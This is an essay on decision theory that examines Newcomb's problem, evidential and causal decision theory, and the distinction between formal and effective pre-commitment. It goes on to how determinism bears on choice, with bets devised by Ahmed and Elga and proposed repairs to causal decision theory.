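# Formal and effective commitment in Newcomb-like problems

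## What is Newcomb's problem, and where does commitment enter it?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A commitment here is whatever makes it certain or likely that an agent will later do a given act. It can be an outside arrangement, such as a contract with a penalty clause or a deposit that the agent forfeits if it backs out. It can also be just the way the agent makes decisions. In 2018, Chris Leong named the first kind formal pre-commitment and the second effective pre-commitment.

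The distinction matters most when somebody predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction before the agent acts. Philosophers call such cases Newcomb-like, after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"), and it keeps the contents. A predictor has already forecast the choice. If it expected one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the second box; if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. To discourage randomizing, it also left the box empty if it expected the agent to decide by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

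Most people now describe the problem with $1,000 in a clear box and a possible million in an opaque one. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both of Nozick's boxes were opaque, and that he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it. The clear box makes the problem easier to describe without changing the structure of the choice.

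The predictor forecasts the agent's choice from facts available at the time and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses, so it need not see the future. In a restatement that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his 1974 *Scientific American* column, Nozick suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had a more everyday version, which Barnett quotes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. A rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept. He has tried this on two hundred people, half of whom took the cash, and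 he was wrong about one of them. To make his prediction, he may have studied her genes, her childhood or her responses to inkblots. Refusing the bill corresponds to one-boxing. Two-boxing looks rather less greedy in this version, since she is only accepting a thousand dollars from a man who can no longer change what is in her account.

### Two ways of doing the sum

Both sides in the dispute accept the same general rule, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in this problem it is usual to let it track dollars. To find an act's expected utility, one lists the ways things might turn out, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the rule so that the point of disagreement shows:

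EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here *w* ranges over the possibilities, *u(w)* is the utility of *w*, and *cr(w : a)* is a placeholder for the agent's confidence in *w* given the act *a*. The dispute is over what should replace this placeholder.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it with the ordinary conditional probability of *w* given that the agent does *a*. The best act is then the one with the best expected outcome, given that the agent does it. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever way the agent chooses. An agent who takes one box gets the million if the predictor was right and nothing otherwise, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p*. An agent who takes both gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor was wrong, so two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000.

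| Accuracy *p* | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff once *p* exceeds 0.5005. The predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip because the possible million is so much larger than the guaranteed thousand. If the clear box held $500,000, the cutoff would rise to 0.75. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle calculated the same cutoff and thought it settled the problem.

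Causal decision theory (CDT) instead fills the placeholder with how likely *w* would be if the agent did *a*, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence, including the contents of the opaque box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in that box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

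EDT and CDT can agree on the value of two-boxing but disagree on the value of one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and an agent knows that it follows CDT. The agent expects to two-box, so it gives the million only a 1% chance of being there and values two-boxing at $11,000. An agent who follows EDT gets the same figure for two-boxing. However, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000, because the predictor has probably put the million there for an agent who one-boxes, while CDT values it at $10,000, because giving up the $1,000 does not change whether the million is there.

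One can argue for two-boxing without using probabilities. Whether or not the million is in the box, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. It depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If one divides them by whether the predictor was right or wrong, neither act is better in both cases, because one-boxing pays more if the predictor was right ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and two-boxing pays more if it was wrong ($1,001,000 against nothing). A defender of two-boxing therefore needs a reason to divide the possibilities by the contents of the box.

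Nozick's reason was that people should base a choice on what it can influence. He imagined a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also disposes people towards scholarship. The son would mildly prefer academic life to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that the disease is coming, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's parentage was settled before he was born. The parallel with Newcomb's problem is imperfect, though, because the son can already infer from his taste for scholarship most of what he could infer from his career, whereas Newcomb's predictor was tracking the choice itself. Nozick admitted that a clear case cannot simply settle an unclear one. He thought that anyone who offers the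 parallel must also explain why the hard case feels harder, without bringing in anything that might justify a different decision.

Many of the letter-writers replied that the predictor would have foreseen anyone who was persuaded by the dominance argument, and would have left that person with $1,000. Nozick answered that two-boxers know this. They expect to leave with $1,000 and still think it right to take both boxes, which provokes the taunt "why ain'cha rich?"

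### How opinion divides

When Nozick tried the problem on friends and students, they split almost evenly, and many on each side thought the other side silly. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four held that no such predictor could exist.

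Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from the latest large survey of the profession in autumn 2020, reports that 39.03% of respondents accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31.19% one-boxing, while 30.81% gave some other answer. These figures are based on 1,071 respondents and exclude 714 who skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough. Decision theorists were much less divided. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Their stronger preference for two-boxing might reflect better understanding, or it might reflect who goes into decision theory and who teaches them. The survey does not show which explanation is right.

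In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends two-boxing by considering how a predictor could work. A moderately good predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns among people and, with existing technology, easily exceed the 0.5005 threshold. Neal thinks anyone who pictures this mechanism will see that taking both boxes is the sensible choice. But Neal argues that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, as it would be on the functionalist view that a mind consists in what its parts do, then a person deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so by CDT's own calculation she should take only one. On this account, CDT's advice depends on how the predictor works, unlike EDT's, which depends only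 on how often the predictor is right.

### Before the prediction

Everything so far concerns an agent standing in front of the boxes. Commitment comes in earlier, and the order of events is what gives it its force:

1. The agent may have a chance to commit itself.
2. The predictor examines the agent and makes its forecast.
3. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
4. The agent chooses.

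Neal insists on ample time for thought between the filling of the box and the choice. The puzzle depends on this because thinking done before the forecast might influence it, and EDT and CDT would then have no reason to disagree.

Suppose the agent learns of the whole set-up in advance and can bind itself, meaning that it can irrevocably fix what it will do at the end. Binding itself to one box causes a change in what the predictor finds on examination, and therefore in what goes into the box. The expected value of this earlier act is therefore the same under CDT as under EDT, and is $990,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. Without binding itself, an agent who follows CDT will take both boxes and can expect $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the means of binding itself.

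Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it "uncontroversial" that anyone who can make this commitment before the prediction should make it. This does not settle the original dispute. Schwarz describes binding as turning the agent's future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. A defender of CDT can therefore recommend binding and still think that nobody who remains free to choose has a good reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

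Some of the people who wrote to *Scientific American* had already noticed that the timing of the prediction mattered. They said that if the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box, so that the predictor would detect that intention. If it came before they had thought about the problem, they would take both. A few added that they hoped to settle on one box and then change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they "gave the predictor too little credit". The predictor is forecasting the final act, and a resolution the agent will later drop is a poor guide to that act, so a commitment is useful only if it lasts until the agent acts.

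EDT and CDT disagree about an agent who had no chance to commit before the prediction. In the standard problem, the agent first learns of the predictor after the opaque box has been filled or left empty. EDT still favours taking one box, by the same calculation as before. CDT favours taking both, because nothing the agent can do now affects the prediction. A defender of CDT may well wish the agent had committed itself earlier, but doesn't regard that as a reason to act now as if it had.

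One might try to stretch the agreement about binding to cover this agent too, by appealing to policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation one might face. An agent could adopt the policy "take one box whenever a predictor has made the offer" now, before hearing that a predictor is on the way. Schwarz notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has endorsed pre-emptive binding of this sort. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he found that many of those who favoured one box were thinking along these lines, and few were following EDT. He found this out by making both boxes transparent. An agent who can see the million learns nothing about it from its own choice, so EDT now favours taking both boxes. After some discussion, many of the students agreed that their reasoning still supported taking one, because being committed to one box makes it likely that the million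 is there.

So one argument for one-boxing belongs to neither theory. It depends only on what the agent was already going to do when the predictor made its prediction. How the agent came to be that way doesn't change the expected payoff. Someone who has signed nothing and staked nothing, but who will in fact leave the $1,000, can expect the million from an accurate predictor just as much as someone with a contract that enforces this choice.

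## What makes a commitment formal or effective?

Leong distinguished formal from effective pre-commitment in an August 2018 post on the online forum LessWrong. Formal pre-commitments include rewriting one's own code, signing a legally binding contract and putting up assets as security. Effective pre-commitment covers any situation in which the agent will, by logical necessity, later take a certain action, whether or not it has made a formal pre-commitment.

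An agent can have a formal pre-commitment, an effective one, or both, because Leong explains the formal kind by listing things an agent can do beforehand and the effective kind by what the agent will do in the end. He also notes that a formal arrangement binds a rational agent only if the terms are right, and that an irrational agent may break it anyway. Suppose someone who cares only about money formally pre-commits to one box by signing a contract that fines her $500 for taking both. The clear box contains $1,000, which is more than the fine, so she will break the contract. She therefore has an effective pre-commitment to two boxes, and a good predictor will leave the opaque box empty.

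An agent can be effectively pre-committed without knowing it. If determinism is true, Leong reasons, earlier facts settle which choice the agent will make, but the agent may find out only when it decides. He sets aside quantum mechanics, which would commit agents to probabilities instead of particular choices. For Leong, a choice only has to be predictable to count as a commitment, though one may doubt that this is enough.

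Leong concludes that only effective pre-commitment matters to a perfect predictor, and that formalities are "unnecessary and possibly misleading". The $500 contract shows how they could mislead. People rely on formal pre-commitments because they are bad at reading one another, and even a detective or a good poker player is worse at it than a perfect predictor. He suspects that discussions of Newcomb's problem dwell on formal pre-commitment partly because people picture the predictor as a shrewd human being they might still outwit.

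Leong is right that a perfect predictor doesn't need a contract as evidence, but an agent may still need one to become a one-boxer. If an agent who follows CDT would otherwise take both boxes, a contract with a large enough fine for doing so changes what she will do, and therefore what the predictor will forecast.

### Formal or legible?

Leong's examples of formal pre-commitment are mostly things that other people can see, though he doesn't make this part of the definition. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry that Leong and other users edited, defines formal pre-commitment as taking "specific legible actions", such as talking about a plan in public, handing over a deposit or rewriting one's source code. "Legible" means that another party can detect the commitment. *Pre-Commitment* also argues that in a deterministic universe every agent is effectively pre-committed to whatever it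 does, and that anyone who knew enough about the agent and its surroundings could predict the act. On this view, formal pre-commitment differs from effective pre-commitment only in being easier to predict.

This is a substantial change, because each of Leong's three examples gives the agent a cause or an incentive to follow through, and talking about a plan in public may give neither. People regularly change their minds in public, often without losing anything. A man could also secretly arrange for a trustee to give his savings to a political party he detests if he ever takes both boxes. That would probably keep him from taking both, and it seems to be a formal pre-commitment by Leong's standard, but hardly anyone could detect it.

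The LessWrong entry also considers whether deciding in advance is enough or whether the agent must set up a penalty as well. According to the entry, a pre-commitment obtains the million as long as it is legible to Omega, the forum's usual name for the predictor, and it binds the agent as long as the agent actually follows through. With a perfect predictor, these conditions are equivalent, because the predictor detects whether the agent will follow through. A weaker predictor might believe a convincing bluff, which would obtain the million without binding the agent, or might fail to notice a sincere resolution.

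Some people who discussed Leong's post preferred other terms. One suggestion was to replace "formal" with "legible". A related comment was that nobody cares about formal pre-commitments except insofar as they help others know about effective ones. That is a fair description of the predictor's interest in them, but it leaves out the agent who needs the penalty to follow through. Commenters also said that many discussions use "commitment" for what Leong calls effective pre-commitment, and that in negotiation theory, appearing committed can matter more than being committed. Plain "commitment" is appealing, but a signed contract is a commitment too, so the shorter term would not distinguish formal from effective pre-commitment.

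### What "formal" runs together

The term "formal" is confusing largely because it mixes three questions: what keeps the agent to the act, who can detect this, and when it began. For an ordinary contract, the answers are obvious. The penalty keeps the parties to their word, both of them can read the document, and the signatures are dated. These features need not occur together, although it is easy to assume that they always do.

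An outside arrangement can keep an agent to an act by changing the payoffs or by removing options. Economists tend to treat these as one thing. In *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the field, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement that restricts a person's future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". Under this definition, removing an option is the most extreme penalty for choosing it. They call a device hard if failure has large economic consequences and soft if the consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account is hard if the saver loses interest after missing a monthly instalment, and a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft.

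Bryan and colleagues want to study people who don't trust themselves to carry out their own plans, so they exclude arrangements meant to influence others, such as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which was supposed to deter an attack. By that standard, a contract to take one box would not count as a commitment device if the agent signed it to get the predictor to fill the box, even though the mechanism is the same as in the savings account.

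Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment* that the philosopher Jon Elster defined commitment more narrowly. For Elster, an agent commits herself by acting now so that fewer alternatives remain open later. Binding herself must also be easier and less burdensome than later doing what she now prefers without having bound herself. In Verbeek's example, an office worker called Ulysses is walking home and will soon pass a bar named the Sirens. He wants to go home for dinner, but he foresees that he will prefer to join his friends once they call out to him. He could take another street, which Verbeek calls causal commitment. Verbeek contrasts this with a case in which Ulysses just decides to go home, and the decision makes it irrational for him to enter the bar, though he still could.

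Whether a bare decision can do so much is a hard question, but Verbeek drew his line according to what holds the agent to the act, regardless of who could see it. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, similarly contrasts penalizing or eliminating one's alternatives with simply being resolute. She suggests that paying for the former "may be a needlessly roundabout route" to benefits that resoluteness could secure.

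Whether a commitment can be detected depends on the observer as well as the agent. Most people cannot see a contract in a locked drawer. Almost nobody can detect a private resolution, although Nozick's graduate student from another planet might find it by measuring the agent's brain. A habit can be easy to detect without a signed agreement. If a colleague has been punctual for ten years, people will plan a meeting around her arrival without asking for a guarantee.

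In a Newcomb-like problem, the agent can influence the prediction only before the predictor makes it. Timing is the easiest of the three to overlook, because "pre-commitment" suggests that anything done before the act is early enough. Sobel's psychologist makes his prediction and any payment on Friday, and offers the woman a thousand-dollar bill on Monday. Suppose that on Sunday she signs a contract that will cost her $5,000 if she accepts the bill. The contract is formal and will probably keep her from accepting, but signing it cannot change what he did on Friday. He may still have paid in the million if he foresaw that she would sign. In that case, she got the money because of whatever was true of her on Friday that made her likely to sign.

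The table classifies five fairly clear cases. The mast example comes from Homer. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them.

| Case | What keeps the agent to the act | Who can detect it | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit | Changed payoffs | Whoever holds the money, and anyone they tell | On payment |
| A contract with a penalty | Changed payoffs | The parties, and anyone they show it to | On signing |
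| Ropes around a mast | Removed options | Everyone on deck | When the crew ties the knots |
| A private resolution | The agent's own way of deciding | The agent, and perhaps a mind-reader | On resolving |
| A settled habit | The agent's own way of deciding | Anyone who has watched for long enough | Gradually, with no clear date |

Leong's "formal" fits the deposit, the contract and the ropes. In each case, something besides the agent's way of deciding keeps the agent to the act. Such commitments aren't reliably visible to others, and a well-known habit may be easier to detect than a deposit with a discreet lawyer. It is therefore clearer to use "formal" for this kind of arrangement and "legible" for a commitment that somebody else can detect, even though most formal commitments are legible to someone.

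### Binding as an extra act or as extra willpower

Philosophers writing about binding faced a similar ambiguity before Leong did. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argued that in some situations perfectly rational agents do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. Meacham then asked what the ability to bind oneself would consist of, and found two natural answers.

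On one account of commitment, the agent has extra acts available. In a decision tree, each node is a point where the agent must choose, and each branch is an act that leads to another node or to a final outcome. Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as a rule that picks one of the available acts in every decision problem. He then adds a "binding act" to each node for every such strategy. This act takes the agent straight to the outcome it would have reached by following that strategy from there on, or at least to one that is the same in the relevant respects, without the choices in between. Meacham also allows partial binding, which fixes what the agent will do if a certain situation comes up and leaves its other choices open.

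The other answer is that the agent has more willpower. The agent still faces every choice in the original decision tree, but it always carries out the plan it has made.

Meacham argues that only the extra acts can help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, whether EDT or CDT. Suppose such an agent has perfect willpower. If it plans to do what the theory recommends at every node, it ends up where it would have without the plan. If it plans to do something the theory forbids at a later node, it cannot carry out the plan and still always follow the theory.

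In Newcomb's problem with advance warning, an agent who follows CDT will bind itself to taking one box if it has a way to do so. If it has only willpower, it can plan to take one box, but when it reaches the boxes, CDT will recommend taking both. If it sticks to the plan anyway, it will probably get the million, but it will have stopped following CDT.

The argument depends heavily on the word "always", so it doesn't show that willpower is useless to people, who can follow a theory most of the time and depart from it when they have made a plan. It also doesn't fully account for cases where the theory permits more than one act. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so if he is sure that each answer leaves the later ones unaffected, the theory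 permits either answer every time, and he might say "0" forever and get nothing. Forming an intention at the start to say "1" would help him, and he could carry it out without departing from the theory. In Newcomb's problem, however, CDT strictly prefers taking two boxes, so an agent can't carry out an intention to take one box without departing from CDT.

Meacham's distinction between extra acts and willpower is a poor match for the distinction between formal and effective commitment. An agent can bind itself without physical or legal restraints. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that it might do so by forming a plan and causing itself to become someone who will "unreflectively follow it", much like the automaton that Schwarz described. This act is as private as any resolution, but it leaves the agent with nothing to decide later. Meacham notes that one might also classify an iron will as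 an act that leads directly to the planned outcome, but he leaves the matter open.

A deposit is also hard to classify. Paying it is an extra act early in the decision tree, but the agent must still choose later between taking one box and taking both. If taking both would forfeit $2,000, CDT now recommends taking one. A formal commitment can therefore help an agent that follows standard decision theory either by removing the last decision or by changing which act the theory recommends at that point.

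### Two readings of "effective"

Leong's definition of effective pre-commitment is very broad. It covers a person who keeps a resolution, as well as Homer's Ulysses, who will stay at the mast because he can't leave, and someone who signs a contract and will comply only to avoid the fine. It even covers a convinced two-boxer, who is effectively pre-committed to taking both boxes. On this reading, a contract that works is one way to make an agent effectively committed, so it makes little sense to ask whether an agent's commitment is formal or effective.

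A narrower reading of commitment requires that the agent will do the act because of its own policy. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives the example of telling yourself to get up early tomorrow. You then get up because you told yourself to, even if you don't feel like it in the morning. You could still stay in bed, and you would face no penalty for doing so.

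The broad reading covers everything a perfect predictor needs to know. Decision theorists mostly argue about the narrow case, since hardly anyone disputes that a penalty can make it rational to take one box.

From here on, "effective commitment" has the narrow meaning, and the broad one is what the agent will in fact do. A commitment is effective in this sense if the agent would still do the act without any outside arrangement. If the woman with the $5,000 contract would accept the psychologist's bill without the contract, her commitment is only formal. If she would refuse the bill anyway, she is effectively committed as well, and the contract only gives her something to show other people. This test works less well for an agent that rewrites its own code, because the arrangement is itself a change to the agent's policy.

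## If actions can be predicted, is every agent already committed?

Leong thought so, at least in a deterministic world, where the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, including an agent's choices. On his broad definition, every agent in such a world is effectively pre-committed to whatever it will do, even if it learns what that is only by deciding.

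An obvious objection is that this makes the notion of commitment too broad. Even someone who hesitates for an hour and then takes both boxes on a whim counts as committed. If everyone is committed to everything they do, "she was committed to it" seems to mean no more than "she did it".

The complaint is only half right. If every agent is committed in Leong's sense, it is uninformative to say that a particular agent is. But a predictor still wants to know which act the agent will do, and Leong's term names that fact. The problem with the term is that "commitment" ordinarily means something stronger.

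### Two women who refuse the money

Take Sobel's rich psychologist, who offers a thousand-dollar bill on Monday and has already paid in a million dollars if he expected a refusal. Suppose he makes the offer to two women, Ruth and Joan, and both refuse. Ruth decided years ago never to accept money from strangers. Joan refuses because her bus is pulling in, and she would have taken the bill if the bus had been a minute late. One might make any of these claims about either woman:

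- She will refuse the bill.
- The past and the laws of nature entail that she will refuse it.
- She would still refuse it if her reasons or her information were somewhat different.

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature entail that both women will refuse. But only Ruth would have refused whether or not the bus was on time, and only she is committed to refusing in the ordinary sense. Nobody who knew Joan would rely on her to turn down money. A psychologist whose predictions are never wrong will still have paid them both.

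Determinism can hold even where an act depends on a single piece of information. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a device that acts against any prediction of its behaviour that somebody reveals to it. Imagine a lamp that lights up when told it will stay dark, and otherwise stays dark. If nobody tells it anything, the past and the laws entail that it stays dark, yet an accurate forecast would have been enough to light it. It would be odd to call the lamp committed to darkness. (Newcomb's predictor avoids this difficulty by keeping its forecast to itself.)

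An act counts as a commitment only if the agent would still do it in somewhat different circumstances, and how different is a matter of degree. Ruth, for example, might take the bill if her child needed an operation. The test for effective commitment is whether the agent would still do the act without any outside arrangement. It covers only that one change in circumstances and doesn't specify which others the act must survive.

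### What has to happen

Talk of what an agent "must" do makes these differences easy to lose. If the psychologist is infallible, then necessarily, if he predicted that Joan would refuse, she refuses. It is tempting to add that he did predict it, and to conclude that she necessarily refuses. That doesn't follow. Necessarily, every widow has been married, but a particular widow need not have been bound to marry. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", the first line below is true of an infallible predictor and does not imply the second, even when the prediction has been made:

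□(predicted → done)

□(done)

Joan could have accepted the bill. He would then have predicted that she would accept.

The same goes for determinism. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed defines propositions as jointly determining an event if the event occurs in every possible world where they are all true. So under determinism, Joan refuses in every world with our past and laws. She may still accept in worlds with a slightly different past, which logic alone doesn't rule out. Leong says that an agent logically must do what it will do, but logic supplies only the conditional.

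Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that facts outside a person's causal control can together entail a fact that is within it. So even though Joan can't change the past or the laws of nature, it doesn't follow that she can't change anything they entail. The past leads to her refusal through her weighing of the bill against the bus, so her deciding makes a difference to what she does. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is enough for free will.

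### Options for an agent who will only take one

A commenter on Leong's post thought that talk of effective pre-commitment mixed two incompatible pictures. We treat someone as an agent by drawing a decision tree in which several branches are open to her and the payoff depends on the path she takes, but if we treat her as effectively committed, we say that the past has left her only one branch. Each picture simplifies a real person, and the commenter argued that using both for the same choice invites contradiction. In the usual tree for Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box at one node and the agent chooses at a later one, so the contents cannot depend on her choice. The commenter concluded that there is no fact about what a rational agent should do in this problem. It is easy to say whether people disposed to take one box end up richer than people disposed to take two, but decision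 theorists claim to be answering a different question.

Leong replied that if the usual idealization breaks down, we can look for a better one. He argued that deciding requires only counterfactuals, which are descriptions of what would happen if the agent took each action, and that the futures they describe don't all have to be really possible.

Leong illustrated this in a related post about a student deciding whether to study for Friday's exam or go to the beach. The student reasons that the universe is deterministic, so the result has been settled since the beginning of time and there is no point in studying. Leong answers that we can look at the world in two ways. We can look at it as it is, with one choice and one result, which is settled partly because the choice is. Or we can add counterfactuals, which gives two possibilities: study and pass, or go to the beach and fail. The student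 has taken the single result from the first view and attached it to both options in the second. Studying would be pointless only if the result were the same in both possibilities.

A chess program does something similar at every move. Its code and the position determine which move it will play, and it finds that move by working out what would follow from the alternatives. Leong suggested thinking of Newcomb's problem as a game between computer programs, since a predictor with a program's source code could simulate that program's choice perfectly.

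So an agent can deliberate about a choice that the past has settled. The commenter still has a point about Newcomb's problem, because it differs from the exam, where studying causes the student to pass. *chocolate ice cream after all*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses a version in which the teacher predicts the marks, and argues that students who stop working because the marks are "already written down" will tend to do worse. But if the marks are written down before anyone studies, studying no longer causes a good mark, and a student who follows CDT and dislikes studying won't study.

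To justify one-boxing with counterfactuals, Leong has to let them differ in what happened before the choice, so that the million is there if the agent takes one box and missing if she takes both. He argues that changing only the decision would be inconsistent, because the agent would be the two-boxing kind until the last moment and then magically take one box. He also denies that his approach involves backward causation, because causes still come before their effects within each counterfactual. A defender of CDT can grant that and still object to his choice of counterfactuals, since the usual version of the theory holds the past fixed and tolerates the sudden switch. Leong admits that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals, and without one his reply shows that a determined agent can decide but doesn't establish how it should.

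### Betting on one's own past

CDT has its own difficulty with determined choices. It holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, which seems to include both the past and the laws of nature. But in a deterministic world the past and the laws together entail the act. Schwarz points out that one therefore cannot hold both fixed and still vary the choice, and Ahmed constructed a bet based on this problem.

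Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. In Leong's terms, P means that Suzie was effectively pre-committed to Bet 2 before humans existed.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
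| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes in determinism and also believes that she is free to choose. Nothing she does now can affect the world of 10 million BC, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she raises her hand to take Bet 1, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. She would win $1 by lowering her hand to take Bet 2, because P would then be true. A bookmaker could therefore collect $1 from every hand-raiser each time they took the bet.

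Ahmed thinks a committed two-boxer would find this case harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, which it closely resembles. Many thoughtful people take two boxes even when the predictor never errs, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The defenders of CDT among them insisted that their theory didn't really recommend Bet 1. It is also respectable to believe in determinism but not in an infallible predictor.

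Ahmed also gives a case of betting on the laws themselves. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, combined the two kinds of bet in a short proof. The proof applies to any theory that rates an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all do this, and differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

Elga describes two problems for an agent who is confident of a deterministic theory D. In the first, she cares only about speaking the truth. Raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D, so surely she should raise it. In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true, where H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand now. She also gets a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Since she can't affect the state of the world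 in 1900, the reasoning behind two-boxing implies that she should keep her hand down.

No theory of this type can give both answers. Write R for probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and K for probabilities on the supposition that she keeps it down. If D is true and she raises her hand, then H is true, so R(H) is at least R(D). A theory that tells her to keep her hand down however large the prize is must treat H as no more probable if she raises it, so K(H) is at least R(H). And if H is true but she keeps her hand down, D must be false, so K(not D) is at least K(H). Put together:

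R(D) ≤ R(H) ≤ K(H) ≤ K(not D)

The first term is her chance of speaking truly by endorsing D, and the last is her chance of speaking truly by denying it. The theory therefore can't favour endorsing D, however good the evidence for D is.

### Ways of repairing CDT

One response is that these aren't real decisions, which is roughly what the commenter said to Leong. The decision theorist James Joyce takes this line about a bet like Suzie's. He holds that if determinism leaves the agent only one possible act, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should weigh her options on the assumption that the deterministic laws don't hold. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, replies that the past might determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to do it. He also describes a bet offered to someone who is almost sure that determinism is true. Betting on determinism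 wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning would have her consider only the case where determinism is false and so bet against it, and it is hard to accept that she should risk $1,000,000 to win $1.

Kment's own proposal keeps the choice and changes how to evaluate it. An agent should hold fixed the facts that her decision doesn't affect, and she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of them. For Suzie, raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, which makes it worth −$1. Lowering it is compatible with them only if P is true, which makes it worth $1. In general, this rule amounts to a mixture of the two familiar theories:

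U(A) = *d* × (EDT's value for A if the act is determined) + (1 − *d*) × (CDT's value for A if it is not)

Here *d* is the agent's probability that facts outside her influence determine what she does, given that those facts permit A. Under this rule, an agent facing Newcomb's problem should take one box if she is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice, even if the predictor is only 99% reliable, and both boxes if she is certain that they don't.

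An agent who is unsure whether her act is determined should usually take one box. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, *d* is the same for both options, and she thinks the million has an even chance of being there if her act is not determined. If her act is determined, the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $11,000. If it is not, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher overall expected value once *d* exceeds about 0.1%. Few people can rule out determinism with that much confidence, so Kment's compromise favours one-boxing far more than it might appear to.

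Kment's rule also produces a strange jump. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of her two acts a 99.99% chance without determining it. The rule then agrees with CDT that two-boxing is better by $1,000. Raising the chance to 99.9999% changes nothing. But if she becomes certain that the past fully determines her act, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Kment answers that the probabilities on which these values depend also jump at that point, because the past then permits only one of the acts. This explains the jump, but it doesn't make it much easier to believe that such a small difference in chance should matter so much.

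Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, also hold that agents face real choices under determinism, but they want to stay closer to CDT. They tell an agent who is evaluating an act to disregard any outcome that she is certain the act could have only if the actual laws were broken. Suzie therefore disregards the outcome in which she raises her hand and wins $10, and she lowers her hand. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the amended theory still recommends two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, which was the point of having CDT.

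Their repair doesn't cover bets on the laws themselves. For those bets, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests that counterfactuals might describe impossible worlds, where the agent acts otherwise even though the past and the laws are as they actually are. Schwarz had explored a similar idea and worried about how anyone could value a contradictory outcome.

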